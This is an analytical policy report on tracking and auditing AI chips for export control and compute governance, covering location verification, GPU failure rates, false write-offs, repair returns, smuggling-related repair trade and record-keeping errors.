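As an inventory, the tool has other gaps. The signed check works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, even though each H100 also holds a key. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* manual, a server appears on the list only after the operator has installed the program and enrolled it. Nvidia could presumably look for unenrolled servers by comparing the list with sales records. The manual also shows that the location group displayed for each server is whatever the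 operator's own program sends. An older manual, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change. If the accounts close once a year, the earliest records could expire by the time an inspector checks them.

Nvidia therefore needs independent evidence of location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines the server data with communications delay to estimate where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 km of the landmark. The operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel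 faster than light. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* as a way to rule out that a chip is farther away than it should be.

The alternatives are more precise but easier to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the accuracy of GPS at 3 to 100 metres, but adds that somebody can fake a GPS signal for about $200. It puts the accuracy of delay measurements at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. If officials estimate distance from ordinary internet delays, an operator with a private fibre line can also cheat these measurements by answering unusually fast, which makes a distant chip seem closer than it is. The speed of light still sets a maximum distance, but the chip could be anywhere within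 a wide circle.

This precision is good enough for export control, where the question is often whether a chip has crossed a border, but it is much too coarse for a stocktaking. Even in the best case, 10 km, the method cannot distinguish a server hall from a warehouse across town.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to secure advanced AI chips sent abroad with a mechanism that can show whether anyone has diverted them. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the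 annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the Act seems likely to become law, though Congress still has to vote on this year's bill.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this, but by the end of the month it had made its own tool compulsory for some customers, which weakens the association's objection.

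The bill makes remote tracking optional. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version filed in June for the House defence bill, permits mechanisms including periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, location checks by timed signals, and periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. A company may use such statements only if it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which would be the beginning of a register. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

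The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that site audits suit data centers with no outside connection. Of these options, only site audits resemble a physical inventory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so an operator could tidy up before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound. It matters most for missing chips, because an operator who knows the date can borrow chips from another site for the week. Signed responses would expose borrowed chips that work, because they hold the wrong keys, but would not expose dead ones.

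### Spares and failed chips

Every remote method requires a chip to have power, a network connection and working circuits. Spares, failed chips and chips on their way to a repairer lack at least one of these. In the example, a perfect remote system would account for 97,000 chips and give no information about the other 3,000, which include all 150 missing ones.

IAPS suggests that officials treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious. But chips also stop reporting when they break or when a technician unplugs them, which happens all the time in a large data center. The June text of the Chip Security Act has the same problem. It would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That confirmation will never come for a chip that has burned out. Requiring reports on failed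 chips would send officials a steady stream of harmless reports, but exempting those chips would let a smuggler avoid a report by declaring a chip broken before selling it.

Remote readings could still make an inspector's visit more productive by reducing the number of chips he has to sample from. If he trusts the signed responses from the 97,000 running chips and has confirmed that they come from the right building, he can draw his whole sample from the 2,850 silent chips that the operator says his staff found by hand. If 100 of those are absent, checking about 84 gives him a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 2,950 if he sampled the full register. This assumes that he recognises every absent chip in his sample, but he may miss one if a dead board with the right label and the wrong package has been put in its place. If he notices only half of such substitutions, he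 needs to check about 168 chips.

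## Writing off failed chips

The operator in the worked example recorded 3,000 chips as destroyed during the year and subtracted them from the book before the count began. Nobody had to find those chips in the count, so none of them could be reported missing. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, they would hide 30 chips, more than the 25 the operator could not explain. Overstating the amount of plutonium in a plant's waste hides missing material in the same way.

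Inspectors could spot false write-offs more easily if they knew how many chips fail. Published figures imply that between 0.4 and 17 per cent of a fleet fails each year. The range is wide largely because the figures are based on counts of different events.

### Errors, interruptions, faults and losses

Many errors do a chip no lasting harm. The memory on Nvidia's AI chips automatically corrects single-bit errors, and a recent chip can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spares.

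Other errors stop the program. When thousands of chips train one model together, a fault in one usually halts the whole job, which engineers call an interruption. They then restart the job from a saved copy, often on mostly the same chips. Some faults disable a chip until somebody resets or repairs it. On Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, an error in one chip's control processor put its server out of use for 23 hours, until staff rebooted it. A write-off is justified only when nobody can return the chip to service.

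Errors are far more common than replacements. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta's Nvidia H100s and older A100s. Over 895 days, 448 A100s produced 14,821 critical errors and staff replaced four chips, or one for about every 3,700 errors. Over 146 days, 608 H100s produced 1,821 errors and staff replaced two chips, or one for about every 900 errors.

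The pattern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, looks similar. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. They found 19,968 errors in CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's chips, but only 188 chip memory errors and 76 cases of an unavailable chip. In 19 of the largest jobs, trying again cleared 22.7 per cent of failures, and undoing a recent code change cleared another 9.2 per cent. Engineers removed machines from the job in 32.5 per cent of cases, but removal does not prove that a machine was faulty. In one incident, the system removed six machines at once, and several days of testing showed that two had defective chips. Writing off every chip in the removed machines would have included many healthy ones.

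### Meta's Llama 3 run

A careless reading of Meta's records from training its Llama 3 model would suggest that 6 per cent of chips fail each year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips at issue here) and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. The paper gives the 148 as 30.1 per cent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 per cent. The error is probably in the percentage, because the individual counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to 100 only after the correction.

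The cluster had up to 16,384 H100s, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by a company that supplies software for managing such clusters. Scaled up to a year, the faulty-GPU interruptions come to

148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6.1 per cent

Adding the memory faults raises the figure to about 9 per cent. But this is a rate of interruptions per chip, which can overstate failures because one bad chip can cause several interruptions, and a chip that halts the job may work again after a reset. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, though this does not prove that few chips died, since automation can drop a server with a dead chip and continue the job. The rate also omits chips that die on the shelf, but this is a smaller error in the other direction.

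Meta's later figures show that the 6 per cent rate can vary widely between training runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions in a job on about 32,000 chips. Faulty computing circuits caused 50 and memory caused 155. Corrupted calculations caused another 37, all of which engineers traced to seven servers. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight chips, the 678 interruptions took about 74 days to accumulate, which gives annual rates of about 0.8 per cent for faulty computing circuits and 2.4 per cent for memory. The 0.8 per cent is about an eighth of the rate in the Llama 3 run.

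Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in interruptions partly to fixing specific failures and partly to isolating misbehaving chips aggressively. An isolated chip no longer causes interruptions, but someone still has to repair it or write it off. A company could therefore report fewer interruptions in a year when it wrote off more chips.

### Studies of other fleets

There is still little data on Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Lablup followed 504 B200 chips from this generation for 55 days in late 2025 and recorded 13 hardware failures, equivalent to 17 per cent a year. This rate also counts failure events rather than chips lost. Fault codes linked ten of the 13 failures to specific servers. Those ten occurred on only seven servers, one of which failed three times. Lablup describes one chip being replaced.

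| Fleet | Period | Event counted | Events | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 55 days | Chip hardware failure | 13 | 17 |
| 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 54 days | Interruption due to a faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1 |
| About 32,000 chips (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 74 days (estimated) | Interruption due to a faulty GPU | 50 | 0.8 |
| 608 H100s (Cui and colleagues) | 146 days | Replacement | 2 | 0.8 |
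| 448 A100s (Cui and colleagues) | 895 days | Replacement | 4 | 0.4 |

The two Delta rows are the closest to a write-off rate, although a manufacturer may be able to repair some of the replaced chips. But the H100 figure is based on only two events, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 3 per cent a year. Heavier use may well wear chips out sooner, and Delta's H100s averaged only 20 per cent utilisation in their early months, while Lablup's chips ran above 99 per cent during stable training.

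*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites much higher hardware failure rates from IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. Hardware includes cables, fans and power supplies as well as chips, so inspectors could not use these figures as a failure rate for chips.

Failure rates also change with age. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that availability in a cluster of roughly 2,000 newly introduced AI chips rose from 86.3 to 98.3 per cent between March and early August 2025 as engineers improved their methods. Availability measures time in use, not permanent loss, but a regime that based its expected failure rate on such a cluster's first month would probably set it too high.

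AI chips have not been in mass use long enough for anyone to know how they age, but evidence from hard drives suggests that failure rates may rise over time. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) recounts an older study of Google's drives, in which the annual failure rate rose from 1.7 per cent in the first year to more than 8.6 per cent in the third. Failure rates also varied by model, manufacturer and vintage.

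### How many chips false write-offs can hide

Suppose that an operator has 100,000 chips and that 6 per cent of them fail permanently each year. This is almost certainly too high for H100s, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The expected number of write-offs is 6,000. If each chip fails independently of the others, the standard deviation is

√(100,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 75

If inspectors knew that the failure rate was exactly 6 per cent, they could apply the nuclear test to the number of write-offs. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting about 247 false write-offs (3.29 × 75).

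In practice, inspectors would not know the failure rate so precisely. If it might as easily be 5 or 7 per cent, an honest operator could write off 5,000 chips or 7,000. One percentage point of uncertainty equals 1,000 chips, more than 13 times the spread due to chance. Treating that point as the standard deviation of the inspectors' uncertainty gives a combined spread of √(75² + 1,000²), or about 1,003 chips. The smallest fraud they could reliably detect is then about 3,300 chips, over 130 times the 25 unreconciled chips in the worked example. A strict threshold for unreconciled chips would achieve little if the operator could divert 3,000 chips by writing them off as failed.

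Uncertainty about the failure rate is like the error from a badly calibrated scale in a plutonium plant, because it does not average out as the fleet grows. Doubling the number of chips doubles this uncertainty from 1,000 to 2,000 chips, but raises the spread due to chance only from 75 to about 106.

Even a standard deviation of 75 is too low, because chips in the same server share power and cooling and may come from the same production batch, so they can fail together. If they always failed eight at a time, the standard deviation would be about 212. The real figure is somewhere in between. Wan and colleagues found that failures in large training jobs usually involve a single machine, but one machine can contain eight chips.

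Even if the true failure rate is lower, an operator can write off working chips as failed when the regime's allowance stays high. At 0.8 per cent, the rate at which Delta's staff replaced H100s, an honest operator with 100,000 chips would write off about 800. If officials had set the normal rate at 6 per cent, based on the Llama 3 run, a dishonest operator with as many chips could write off another 5,200 working ones and still report a normal failure rate.

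Better data would make the estimated failure rate more precise. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, so 400 confirmed failures would give the rate to within about 5 per cent of its value. If the true rate were 1 per cent a year, this would require observing 40,000 chips for a year, which the largest operators could easily do. For a fleet of 100,000, the uncertainty in the expected number of failures would fall to about 50 chips a year. But the rate would apply only to chips of the same model at a similar age and workload.

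Another problem is that the failure data would come from the operators themselves. An operator who padded his write-offs from the first year would help set a baseline that made the padding look normal. Inspectors can use failure rates to decide whom to visit first, but they need evidence about individual chips to decide whether a write-off is genuine.

### Keeping the dead chip

The most useful rule would require operators to keep every failed chip until an inspector has had a chance to examine it. Inspectors could then sample the failures, using the same formula as for chips in racks. If 1,000 of 6,000 write-offs were false, an inspector with only the failure statistics described above would probably miss the fraud, but one who asked to see 18 of the parts, chosen at random, would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false write-off. For the same chance with 60 false write-offs,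 the inspector would need to see about 292 parts. With 17, which would be enough H100s to exceed the draft treaty's threshold, the inspector would need to see about 970.

This assumes that the inspector recognises any false write-off he checks. An empty place on the shelf is obvious, and if the operator has labelled a working chip as failed, the inspector can plug it into a test machine. It is again difficult to detect a dead chip that carries the label of the chip it replaced. If inspectors noticed only half of these substitutes, the sample would have to double to 36. Broken chips would also become valuable to smugglers, who could buy them as stand-ins.

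How a chip fails affects how well anyone can identify it afterwards. Both H100s that Delta's staff replaced had memory faults. A chip with bad memory may still start up and sign a challenge with its built-in key, so a compute regime could require the operator to collect a signed response before removing it. The four A100s had failed to boot, so only labels and marks can identify them. Inspectors should sample such chips more heavily.

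### Fault logs

Logs are cheaper to collect than parts, but they are weaker evidence. Nvidia's driver records numbered fault codes, called XID errors, which an operator could submit with each write-off. But many of these errors require only a restart, so an XID error doesn't prove that a chip has failed permanently.

Memory records are more specific. According to Lablup, a chip flags itself for replacement once eight rows in one bank of memory have failed beyond correction. But even these records match actual replacements only loosely. Delta's H100s logged eight failures to replace a bad row, and staff replaced two chips.

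Some chips also fail without producing a fault code. Three of the 13 hardware failures in Lablup's cluster produced no XID fault code. The chip that staff replaced had corrected memory errors in 254 rows over about 55 days, also without an XID code, before the server stopped recognising it. A rule that required a fault code would have wrongly rejected this write-off.

A healthy chip can also produce errors. Over one month, Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in large jobs to their causes, and 41 came from users' code. An operator who wanted to make a healthy chip look faulty could run a faulty program on purpose or edit the log. Sending each record to an outside party when the fault occurs, perhaps through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, would make later editing harder, but it would not stop an operator from causing errors deliberately.

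Logs are most useful for checking whether a chip's history is consistent with its reported failure. A chip that ran normally until the hour it was written off deserves a closer look than one whose memory had been deteriorating for weeks.

### Witnessed destruction

Destroying a written-off chip prevents anyone from reviving it and lets the operator stop storing it. The draft treaty requires the treaty body to certify the destruction. But a witness who watches 1,500 boards go into a shredder can only count the boards, not confirm which chips they carried. The witness has to identify the chips beforehand, because they can't be identified from the fragments.

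Failed chips would sit in a sealed store between quarterly visits. In a single visit, inspectors could reasonably check the seals, count the chips, examine a random sample and watch every chip being shredded. If identifying a chip took ten minutes, a sample of 300 would take about 50 hours, while all 1,500 of a quarter's failures would take 250. Two inspectors could handle the sample in less than a week. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, there would be only about 250 failed chips a quarter, and they could examine every one.

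### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Losing warranty replacements would probably cost operators more than storing failed chips. A manufacturer usually wants a faulty part back before it replaces it for free, so an operator required to keep the part could lose the replacement. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, each chip is worth about $31,000. If 1 per cent of an operator's 100,000 chips failed in a year, all under warranty, the operator could lose about $31 million. Letting the manufacturer hold the failed chips for inspection would avoid most of this cost, provided the manufacturer confirmed which chips it had received.

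Only the write-off would have to wait for an inspector, which weakens the objection operators would probably also raise about delay. They need a replacement within minutes, and large training clusters already keep spares for this purpose. Lablup's had three spare servers alongside the 60 in use. An operator could swap a broken chip immediately and keep it on the book as "failed and held" until it was written off. A waiting period would even prevent mistakes, because suspect machines often turn out to be healthy. Delay would be a real burden if the regime capped the number of chips an operator could own, because dead chips would count against the cap until they were destroyed.

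Confidentiality is a more serious concern for logs than for failed parts. The main memory of an AI chip loses its contents when the power goes off, so a dead chip should reveal little about the model it was training. But a competitor with detailed monitoring data could follow the stages of a training run. For example, Lablup could tell from chip utilisation and storage traffic when the training job saved its progress. The usual interval between saves changed from 2.2 hours to 3.3 and then to 1.4 as the developers moved on to longer texts.

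To check a write-off, an inspector would probably need only the chip's identifier, the time of the fault, the fault code and the memory's repair history. Manufacturers might still object that these records, added together, would show which models break most often. Inspectors could keep the totals confidential, but they would need them, because a sudden rise in one operator's losses is one of the few warnings they would get before opening the store.

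## Tracking chips sent for repair or replacement

A failed chip often leaves the building before anyone has decided whether to write it off. If it is under warranty, the operator returns it to the manufacturer, which may repair it, send a different one or refund the price. In the worked example, 60 of the 150 chips that staff could not find were at repairers.

When nuclear material moves between plants, accountants check the shipper-receiver difference, which is the gap between what the sender records as sent and what the recipient records as received. Small differences are normal with plutonium, because the two plants measure the same batch with different instruments. For chips, the difference should be zero, and the parties should compare identifiers as well as totals, because a crate can hold the right number of chips and still include the wrong chip.

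### The steps of a return

Nvidia's procedure begins with a support case. According to its support guide, an engineer must confirm that the customer is entitled to service and that the fault requires a return before the company issues a return authorisation. The authorisation number must accompany the part. The table shows what happens to one chip in an exchange, in which the manufacturer keeps the faulty chip and sends another.

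| Step | Operator's book | Manufacturer's book | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "In service" becomes "failed and held" | No change | The book still lists a dead chip as running |
| Return authorisation | Adds the authorisation number | Opens an expected return | The authorisation names a server, not a chip |
| Shipment | Chip becomes "in transit" | No change | The chip never leaves, or a different one goes into the box |
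| Receipt | Removes the chip once the manufacturer confirms | Adds the chip | The number on arrival is not on the shipping list |
| Repair or scrapping | No change | Chip goes into stock or becomes "destroyed" | The chip gets a new number, or survives as scrap |
| Replacement | Adds the new chip on arrival | Removes it once the operator confirms | The new chip arrives before the old one has left |

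If the repairer will return the same chip, the operator keeps it on its books as "under repair", and the repairer records only that it is holding the chip.

Working chips may also be sent back with failed ones. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover the servers that Nvidia sells under its own name, let the company choose whether to take back a part or the whole product. If one chip fails in an eight-chip server, Nvidia may therefore take back the seven working chips as well, and the ledger needs an entry for all eight.

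For chips in other companies' servers, Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) direct the customer to the server's manufacturer for a replacement. That adds a third company's records, and a second handover if the manufacturer passes the chip on to Nvidia. The terms also require the customer and Nvidia to jointly inventory the products under support each year. This resembles a physical inventory, but Nvidia uses it to bill for support on newly bought products, so it has much more reason to look for chips the customer left off the list than for listed chips that are missing.

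### When the replacement arrives first

Manufacturers want the faulty part back, but they sometimes ship a replacement before it arrives. Under the DGX terms, Nvidia ships a replacement by the next business day after approving the return, and some customers pay for delivery within four hours. The customer then has ten days to hand the old part to the carrier.

During that time, the register may have only one entry for two chips. If a clerk overwrites the old serial number when technicians install the new chip, the faulty one disappears from the register while it is still in the building, and no later count will show it as missing. The operator should add the new chip to the register when it arrives and keep the old one listed until the manufacturer confirms receipt. An operator with 100,000 chips would then have 100,001 on the register for a few days.

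If the old part does not come back in time, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and invoices the customer at the current list price. It can also extend the deadline or waive the return. These terms suit a seller, who mainly needs to be paid, but a compute regime needs to know where the chip is. An operator who wanted an extra chip could claim a fault, keep both chips and pay the invoice, and Nvidia's accounts would show nothing outstanding. Some customers keep failed parts openly. Nvidia's *Value Add Support Services* offers "media retention" to customers whose parts may contain sensitive data, but does not specify whether AI chips qualify.

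Fraudsters have exploited advance replacement at other companies. In April 2009 the U.S. Department of Justice (2009) announced that Michael Daly, who ran a company in Massachusetts, had pleaded guilty to a $15.4 million fraud against Cisco, a maker of network equipment, involving more than 1,300 false requests for replacement parts. In an earlier announcement, *Massachusetts Man Charged with Defrauding Cisco of Millions of Dollars*, prosecutors alleged that he used false identities in 39 states and sent back either no parts or parts of little or no value. Another man pleaded guilty in 2020 to a similar scheme against Cisco, Sony and others, in which more than 200 false claims succeeded, according to the IRS, the American tax agency.

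Daly's fraud lasted more than three and a half years even though Cisco was losing its own money, so a regime probably cannot rely on a manufacturer's commercial controls alone. Counting boxes will not detect a worthless part in the right box, so the person who opens the box has to read the part's identifier.

American export law already requires one-for-one exchange in some cases. The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets companies send replacement parts abroad without a licence if each one replaces a part in lawfully exported equipment. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly, and exporters may not use the rule to stockpile spares. As of December 2025, this was one of the few exceptions open to advanced AI chips bound for China and other restricted destinations, according to BIS's *License Exceptions*.

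In principle, the rule keeps the number of working chips abroad constant. But its special requirement to keep a certificate of destruction or return applies only to certain military goods and security scanners, not to AI chips. An inspector might therefore find no document proving that the old chips came back.

A stricter regime could rule out next-day replacement, as the draft treaty would by requiring 14 days' notice before any transfer. Officials could avoid this by giving standing approval for exchanges of chips of the same model, as long as both parties reported the chips' identifiers within a day or two.

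### Refurbished chips and refunds

The replacement may be a repaired chip, since Nvidia's terms allow it to use refurbished units. Suppose Nvidia repairs chip A and sends it to another customer. If the chip keeps its identifier, the register shows A moving from one owner to the next. But if the repairer gives it a new serial number, the same chip appears in the register as B. The manufacturer's record for A is then never closed, and there is no record of B leaving a factory. Inspectors would see one missing chip and one unexplained chip, perhaps in different countries, and could reasonably suspect undeclared production.

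The repairer can prevent this by reporting the old and new numbers in a single entry, as nuclear operators do when they rename a batch. The key inside the chip offers an independent check, because it stays with the package when the board changes. Even a chip that wasn't working when it arrived can sign a challenge after it is repaired, and the manufacturer should be able to look up the key's original serial number.

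If Nvidia can neither repair nor replace a product, it refunds the price and no chip comes back. A ledger that closes an entry only when a chip is received would keep this one open forever, so it also needs a way to close an entry when the customer gets a refund. The faulty chip still exists and belongs on the manufacturer's book.

### Scrap that somebody can repair

A manufacturer may scrap a chip that would cost more to repair than it is worth, but others may still be able to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists two fatal faults: a cracked die and delamination of the interposer (the layer that connects the processor to its memory). Both are relatively rare. Independent workshops can probably replace small components such as capacitors, fix damaged pins and resolder the package to its board.

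Like operators, repairers should therefore keep scrapped chips on their books until a witness has seen them destroyed, so that an employee or a waste dealer cannot quietly sell them. This may save inspectors work, because a single visit to a manufacturer's scrap store would cover failed chips from many operators.

In July 2025 Reuters interviewed firms in Shenzhen, China, that repair Nvidia chips which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Two of them said about a dozen small companies offered the service. One said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a testing room that could hold 256 servers. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month. They worked mainly on H100s, but also on A100s and other chips.

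At full capacity, these two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year. Reuters' industry sources said a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply a stock of very roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This is not an estimate of smuggling, because the repair figures are maximums supplied by the firms themselves and some of the chips may be A100s, which were on sale for more than two years before the ban. But the United States banned H100 sales to China before the chip was launched, so a steady trade in repairing H100s is good evidence that many reached the country.

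Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, but repair prices there suggest that smugglers' customers can manage without its warranty. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. A server with eight H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China, cost more than a million yuan, or about 125,000 per chip. Nvidia's spokesman told Reuters that using restricted chips without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", but refusing official service will not make diverted chips useless. The repair trade also gives discarded chips and boards a resale value.

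### Replacement parts for Megaspeed

Official service can also continue after sales stop. In June 2025 Nvidia banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies accusations of passing chips to China. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an Nvidia spokesman told The Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that the US Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban.

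The spokesman's account, as Stanciuc reports it, includes no quantities and does not specify whether the components included AI chips. If they did, and Megaspeed returned every old chip, it gained no computing power beyond what it had already bought. If Megaspeed kept the old chips, the repair channel supplied a company that Nvidia had officially cut off. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a list of identifiers for the chips sent each way. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed has needed a licence to buy sensitive American technology since 23 November, when Commerce put the company on its trade blacklist.

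The permission was in line with wider policy. American guidance from May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them, according to Aaj News' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. There is a good argument for letting service continue. Customers with official service must send faulty chips to a company that can read their serial numbers. Without it, they may turn to workshops that report to nobody. But the argument holds only if the manufacturer insists on getting the old chip back and records which one it received.

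### Separating delay from loss

Suppose that a large operator sends 500 chips a month for repair and gets the same chips back after 60 days on average. The number away at any time is the monthly rate multiplied by the turnaround in months:

500 × 2 = 1,000

These 1,000 chips are legitimately absent. If an operator sent 0.8 per cent of its chips for repair each year, it would need a fleet of about 750,000 to have this many returns.

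If five of the 500 chips sent out each month never come back, 60 will be missing after a year, but the number of open returns will have risen only from 1,000 to 1,050. It would rise by the same amount if repairs took 63 days instead of 60. The age of the open returns distinguishes the two cases. The figures in the table are calculated for normally distributed repair times with a standard deviation of 15 days.

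| Situation after a year | Open returns | Open for more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs take 60 days on average | 1,000 | About 2 |
| Repairs take 63 days on average | 1,050 | About 4 |
| Repairs take 60 days, and 5 chips a month never return | 1,050 | About 47 |

With a 90-day limit, losses stand out because delayed chips are eventually returned, while lost ones stay overdue. But an overdue return does not prove theft. If a parts shortage pushed the average repair time to 90 days, about 250 legitimate returns a month would exceed the limit.

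The operator should therefore have to ask the repairer about each overdue chip. If the repairer can produce it, the return is late and the operator can have an extension. If the repairer has scrapped or renumbered it, somebody has to correct the records. If the repairer never received it, there is a shipper-receiver difference, and the chip belongs on the missing list.

A 90-day limit gives a thief a long head start, so shipments need their own shorter limit. If transport takes five days each way, about 167 of the 1,000 absent chips are in transit and 833 are with repairers, who can confirm each one by its identifier. If repairers had to do this within 14 days of shipment, a chip that never arrived would be noticed after two weeks.

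A dishonest repairer could confirm chips that he does not have, so inspectors have to visit repairers too. If 20 of the 833 confirmations were false, checking a random sample of about 116 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An operator could also restart the clock on an absent chip by recording it as returned and then, the next day, as sent out again. To prevent this, the regime could require a signed response from the repaired chip, taken on site, before accepting the first return.

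## Correcting record errors

Repairs explain some of the chips that staff cannot find, and mistakes in the register explain others. In the worked example, 30 mistyped serial numbers and 35 unrecorded replacements made 65 chips look missing and another 65 look unlisted. Those figures were illustrative, and the cluster studies cited earlier count only hardware faults, so evidence on how often an honest list of serial numbers is wrong has to come from other inventories, here mainly military ones.

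The rules for correcting records matter as much as the error rate. A regime has to let operators fix honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator could use the same permission to remove stolen chips from its records.

### What each mistake looks like in a count

| Mistake in the register | What the count shows |
|---|---|
| Serial number mistyped | One missing chip and one unlisted chip |
| Chip entered twice under the same number | Neither, but the book total is one too high |
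| Chip entered under two numbers, such as the board's and the package's | One missing chip |
| Move to another site not recorded | One missing chip at the old site, one unlisted at the new |
| Arrival entered late | One unlisted chip |
| Departure entered late | One missing chip |
| Working chip recorded as destroyed or lost | One unlisted chip |
| Seller or server builder still lists a chip that the buyer has registered | One missing chip at the seller or builder |
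| Wrong model | Neither, but the total computing power is wrong |

Typing errors are the easiest to prevent. Staff can scan a chip's serial number or read it electronically instead of typing it. When they do have to type it, a check digit (a final character calculated from the others) catches most mistakes.

A wrong model entry is harder to notice because the serial number still matches. If a clerk entered 1,000 H100s as an older chip with a third of the performance, every chip would be present at the count, but the register would understate the site's capacity by about 667 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can find this mistake by comparing the register with the model each chip reports.

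### Weapons sent to Ukraine

The United States keeps a database of the serial numbers of certain missiles, launchers and night-vision devices that it and its allies have given to Ukraine. Officials must check each item within 90 days and then once a year. Prices range from about $14,000 for the reusable grip that fires a Stinger missile to $514,000 for an air-to-air missile, roughly the range from a single AI chip to a server full of them. Like chips, the items pass through several organisations on the way to their users.

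DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that in June 2023 the checks were overdue for weapons worth $1.005 billion out of $1.699 billion, or 59 per cent. An overdue check does not mean that a weapon is missing, and the inspector general did not try to find out whether anybody had diverted weapons.

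In a sample of 174 weapons added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023, officials had entered 144, or 83 per cent, between 4 and 27 days after the weapon went to Ukraine. The other 30 had no transfer date. The database gave the wrong date for the next check for 73 weapons, or 42 per cent. Fourteen scans by American or Ukrainian staff had never reached the database.

Most of these mistakes concern dates, but late entries can distort a count. The operator in the example receives 12,000 chips a year and ships out 4,000. If clerks took 27 days to enter each movement, about 890 chips would be unlisted and 300 would seem to be missing on any given day. With a delay of two days, which the American office said it had reached for scanned inventories by June 2023, the figures would be about 66 and 22. Each entry should therefore give both the date of the movement and the date the clerk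 recorded it, so that accountants can work out which chips belonged on the register at the cut-off.

A single oversight can also produce many errors. In March 2022 the US Army emailed a list of serial numbers to the database office, but staff there overlooked the message and didn't enter the numbers until 14 months later. Partly for this reason, the database lacked more than half of the Stinger grips that Ukraine had received by February 2023. The wrong check dates also had a single cause, which was that the software gave every weapon the same category code and so the same due date. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had reported this fault in 2019. An inspector who treated each wrong entry as a separate mistake would think the office far more careless than it was.

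Ukraine's forces also at first reported how many missiles they had fired, but not which ones, so thousands of fired missiles stayed on the list as active and overdue. Certificates of destruction have to identify each chip so that destroyed chips don't stay on the list in the same way.

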